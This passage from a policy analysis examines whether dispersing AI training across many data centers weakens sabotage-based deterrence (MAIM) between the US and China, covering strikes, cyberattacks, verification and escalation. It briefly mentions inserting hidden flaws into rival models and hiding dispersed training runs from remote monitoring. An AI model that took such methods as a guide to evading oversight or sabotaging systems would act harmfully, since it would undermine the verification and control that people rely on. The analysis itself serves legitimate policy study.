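Having more sites does make that share harder to destroy. Huawei's data center at Horinger holds about 5 percent of China's AI computing power. If no other Chinese site is larger, an attacker would have to disable at least 10 sites to remove half of the total and at least 18 to remove 90 percent. The real numbers would be much higher, because most sites are smaller. The model's author expects that a delay of several years would require attacking several dozen targets, counting both data centers and the chip industry, and considers that figure conservative.

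### Which assumptions matter most

The model assumes that the defender keeps building. Its author acknowledges that investors and insurers would be wary of data centers that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, but assumes that the government would pay instead. If construction stopped after a 90 percent loss, the country could recover only by improving its algorithms. Recovery would take 25 months if the algorithms became three times as efficient every year, or 15 months if they became six times as efficient. Progress would probably be slower than before, though, because only a tenth of the chips would be left for experiments.

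The delay is also longer when computing power grows more slowly. A strike that destroys 90 percent of existing compute just before the milestone delays it by 7 months if computing power triples every year, 11 months if it doubles and 19 months if it grows by half. The same strike would therefore cause a longer delay in a country whose chip supply was already tight. China may be such a country, since the author expects its share of world compute to fall.

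The model is based on the assumption that AI systems will increasingly do algorithmic research themselves, which would speed up progress and make lost hardware matter less. If that assumption is wrong, attacks would cause more delay than they do in the model. But a rival would also have less reason to attack, because rapid self-improvement is the main way a small lead could become overwhelming.

The model covers only attacks on compute. It leaves out damage to power grids, the loss of researchers and the general disruption of a war, all of which could add to the delay. It also leaves out the possibility of a settlement, which a government might accept because the war was too damaging, even if it had enough chips to continue.

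### Would a threat of delay deter anyone?

Oscar Delaney considers an attack effective if it sets a country back by at least six months. Many of the attacks in the model would meet that standard. It is more doubtful whether the prospect of an attack would change a government's behavior beforehand.

David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, in a series that does not speak for the whole institute. He separates deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to leave it worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging AI projects is meant as denial, but he expects it only to delay them. A state that hopes for permanent dominance, or fears that a rival will achieve it, may well accept a delay. To deter such a state, its rival would have to threaten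 things unrelated to AI, and threats of punishment tend to be less stable than denial and more likely to escalate.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state that gives up its AI program to avoid an attack loses the same thing the attack would have taken, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack never comes. Multi-site training strengthens this objection. If a project expects to keep, say, 70 percent of its computing power after an attack, it stands to lose much less by carrying on than by stopping.

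Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. If states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, above all AI research without human involvement, a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. They hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can agree on limits and verify them. A possible delay of one to five years fits that aim better than it fits a permanent stalemate, which the model's author considers dangerous to rely on. But the delay helps only if governments use it to reach an agreement, and an attack could make them less willing to try.

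Analysts also disagree about when a state would act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. They think distributed training could add to the difficulty by making a project harder to see and to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect AI research without human involvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Abecassis notes that others think it could happen too fast for rivals to react.

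Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. Distributed training appears in the review as a reason why the United States might refuse to back down. If it reduced the chance of backing down to 40 percent, the total would fall to 17 percent. If it also reduced the chance that China could cause a six-month delay to 40 percent, the total would be 11 percent.

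Delaney replies to the point about distributed training that computing power is very centralized, and that protecting it would take money, as well as time in which China could catch up. This argument still holds for the United States, whose largest sites have kept growing, but it is less convincing for China, whose computing power is more spread out. Delaney adds that China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or simply say that it had, so that the United States could not trust them with military tasks. Spreading training across more sites would not remove that doubt.

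### More targets make a limited strike look like a war

A threat is credible only if the state making it would be better off carrying it out. In simple terms, an attack makes sense when:

p × B > C

Here B is the harm the attacker expects if its rival succeeds, p is the chance that the attack prevents that harm, and C is the harm the attacker expects from retaliation and escalation. Suppose B is 100, p is 0.6 and C is 30. The attack prevents an expected harm of 60 and causes the attacker an expected harm of 30. If spreading training across more data centers lowers p to 0.4 and the larger attack doubles C to 60, the attack prevents an expected harm of only 40, which is less than C, and the rival has little reason to believe the threat.

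Attacking many sites is riskier because the conflict is more likely to escalate. A state can present a strike on two or three buildings as a limited act and offer to negotiate straight afterwards. It could hardly do so after hitting dozens of sites across a rival's territory, because the rival might see such a broad attack as the start of a general war, especially if many of the buildings also served hospitals, banks or the armed forces.

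Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The 2026 model has only several dozen targets. A state might just manage to attack that many with conventional weapons, at enormous risk. If a project split the same computing power among hundreds of sites, attacking them all would probably be impossible without nuclear weapons.

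Deterrence is still possible. A government that believed its survival was at stake would set B far above 100 and might attack even with a poor chance of success. It might also misjudge its chances.

Wildeford and Delaney noted that governments see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expected these attitudes to change once governments understood the stakes. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in 2026 have since weakened the taboo, but Iran acted during an existing war and hit sites in countries without nuclear weapons. A peacetime strike on the United States or China would hit a nuclear-armed country with no war already under way.

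### Where an attacker might turn instead

If physical strikes on data centers become too difficult, a rival may instead attack the software, since every site in a run uses the same training code. A cyberattack is also less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

Spreading out the computing power can still make some cyberattacks harder. Abecassis notes that malicious software meant to damage equipment works less well when different organizations run different kinds of hardware. The operators would probably notice the software before it reached most of the machines, and could turn the machines off. Chinese computing power has some of this protection because it has many owners and brands of chip. A project that standardized its chips and software to make training easier would lose some of it.

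A cyberattack also tends to work only once, because the defender repairs the weakness it exploited. In war games that Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down. Abecassis had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any of these games, though there were only a few.

Chip production is a more concentrated target than computing power. At most about a dozen plants make and package the most advanced AI chips, and spreading finished chips over more data centers does not protect those plants. But the most important plants are in Taiwan, so attacking them would involve another country and damage the electronics industry worldwide. To cause much delay, an attack would also have to come early, when the attacker has the least evidence to justify it.

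Dispersal could lead a desperate attacker to choose a more escalatory attack as well as a less escalatory one. One option Delaney gives against hardened and distributed projects is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics across a very large area and set AI back by years. Separate sites would offer little protection against that. But using nuclear weapons would invite nuclear retaliation, so few governments would believe the threat unless war had already broken out.

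### Would spreading encourage a race or calm one?

Supporters of MAIM see vulnerability as useful because, if each side can disable the other's most dangerous project, neither can safely make a bid for dominance. A defender of MAIM, commenting on the article by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes. States might agree not to harden their data centers, or to keep computing power centralized even when they could spread it out. The commenter accepts that a state could undermine the arrangement by dispersing its chips and hiding its progress, and can imagine rivals treating this as an act of war.

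Mazarr reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first over AI programs they could not observe clearly. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make such attacks pointless by dispersing, hiding and hardening their systems. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, similarly propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient.

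The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring, because a submarine that survives a first strike preserves its owner's ability to retaliate, while an AI project that survives an attack keeps moving towards the capability the attacker feared. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, making the project hard to attack removes rivals' last chance to prevent that.

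Mazarr doubts that any such moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the resulting products, so a rival could fall somewhat behind without facing immediate defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Spreading training across many data centers makes both sides safer if Mazarr is right, but it may protect a bid for dominance if leads can grow as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

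RAND's game-theoretic study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the concern about sabotage. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the two countries the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does, so both end up sabotaging. This depends on sabotage being worthwhile. If spreading training across many data centers made attacks achieve little and risk a great deal, restraint could become the better choice for both.

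Even if the world would be calmer once projects were dispersed, the transition could be dangerous. Moving chips, laying fiber and preparing software take months or years. A rival that noticed might conclude that it had to attack before the work was finished or lose the option permanently. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines this kind of temptation to go to war to secure an advantage or deny one to a rival. A gradual spread for commercial reasons would be less alarming than a sudden one on government orders.

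### Verifying an agreed limit

If the two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want to know that the other was complying. Delaney argues that without this confidence both would feel pressure to cheat first, and that a stable standoff depends on good verification.

If a forbidden training run needs a gigawatt of power in one place, satellites and power records can reveal most of the places where it might happen. Those methods don't work if the run can use fifty ordinary data centers. An agreement that limited only the size of each cluster would also fail, because a developer could stay under the limit at every site while combining the sites in one run.

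Abecassis wants states to act long before anyone builds a dangerous model, and suggests putting the limit on advanced chip manufacturing or on the concentration of chips in data centers. Multi-site training undermines the second option but leaves the first largely intact, since a dispersed run needs at least as many chips as a centralized one. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. If large runs could use many sites, an agreement would have to rely more on such measures and less on watching a few buildings.

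Spreading a training run across more sites may make it easier to catch in random inspections. Suppose inspectors have a complete list of data centers, visit a random 10 percent of them and always recognize a forbidden run. They would have a 10 percent chance of finding a run at a single site, about 65 percent if it used ten sites, and over 99 percent if it used fifty. These assumptions are generous, since governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to commercial and perhaps military buildings, and the list would have to include every site. But the example shows that spreading a run out mainly hides it from remote monitoring.

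States could also use the agreement to require developers to carry out all training runs above a certain size at a few registered sites, as MAIM's defender suggests. Any large dispersed run would then break the rules. But both countries would be keeping their most valuable computers where the other could attack them, and neither is likely to accept that without a good deal of trust.

### The American and Chinese cases

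Most people in this debate assume China would be the attacker, because the United States is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in 2025. If an attack delayed American AI by a year while China's work continued, China would move from six months behind to six months ahead. The same delay to China would extend the American lead from six months to eighteen. In theory, then, China has more to gain from a successful attack.

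China is also much less able to carry out a first strike. The model's author considers one almost infeasible, because the United States has far more computing power to destroy and China's armed forces are less able to fight so far from home. An attack on chip production would hurt China too, since it still depends heavily on Nvidia chips that it buys legally or through smugglers. If the United States responded in kind, China could end up further behind than when it started.

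American companies would therefore gain less from spreading out their training than the size of their sites suggests. Distance and the threat of retaliation already protect them from most physical attacks, though not from cyberattacks or sabotage on the ground. They also have the fast fiber and spare hardware to train across several sites if they need to. The American government would find it harder to take chips from competing private companies and give them to one project. Delaney suggests that people who want the United States to race ahead should support distributed training and hardened data centers, while those who want both sides restrained should favor remote sites, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

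China has stronger reasons than the United States to be able to spread a training run across many data centers, because it has fewer chips to fall back on and the United States has more long-range weapons. China's computing power is already scattered, and state-owned companies control much of it, so after an attack the government could probably pool what remained faster than Washington could. But each additional site makes training less efficient, and China has less computing power to spare. Dispersing data centers also would not protect China's advanced chip plants, which are few and on its own territory.

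An American threat may also target a goal that is not China's main one. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, is rising on Beijing's list of priorities. It is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. China might spread its data centers to save energy and use idle chips, and Washington might interpret this as preparation for a race to AGI.

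CNAS recommends that US officials run an exercise to work out when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Some accounts present this as a proposal to attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, says that the CNAS report suggests military strikes and that critics widely called the idea reckless. The recommendations listed in CNAS's own summary include the exercise but no strikes. They also call for diplomatic channels with China on AI, which the two countries' leaders had told their officials to set up after meeting in Beijing in May 2026.
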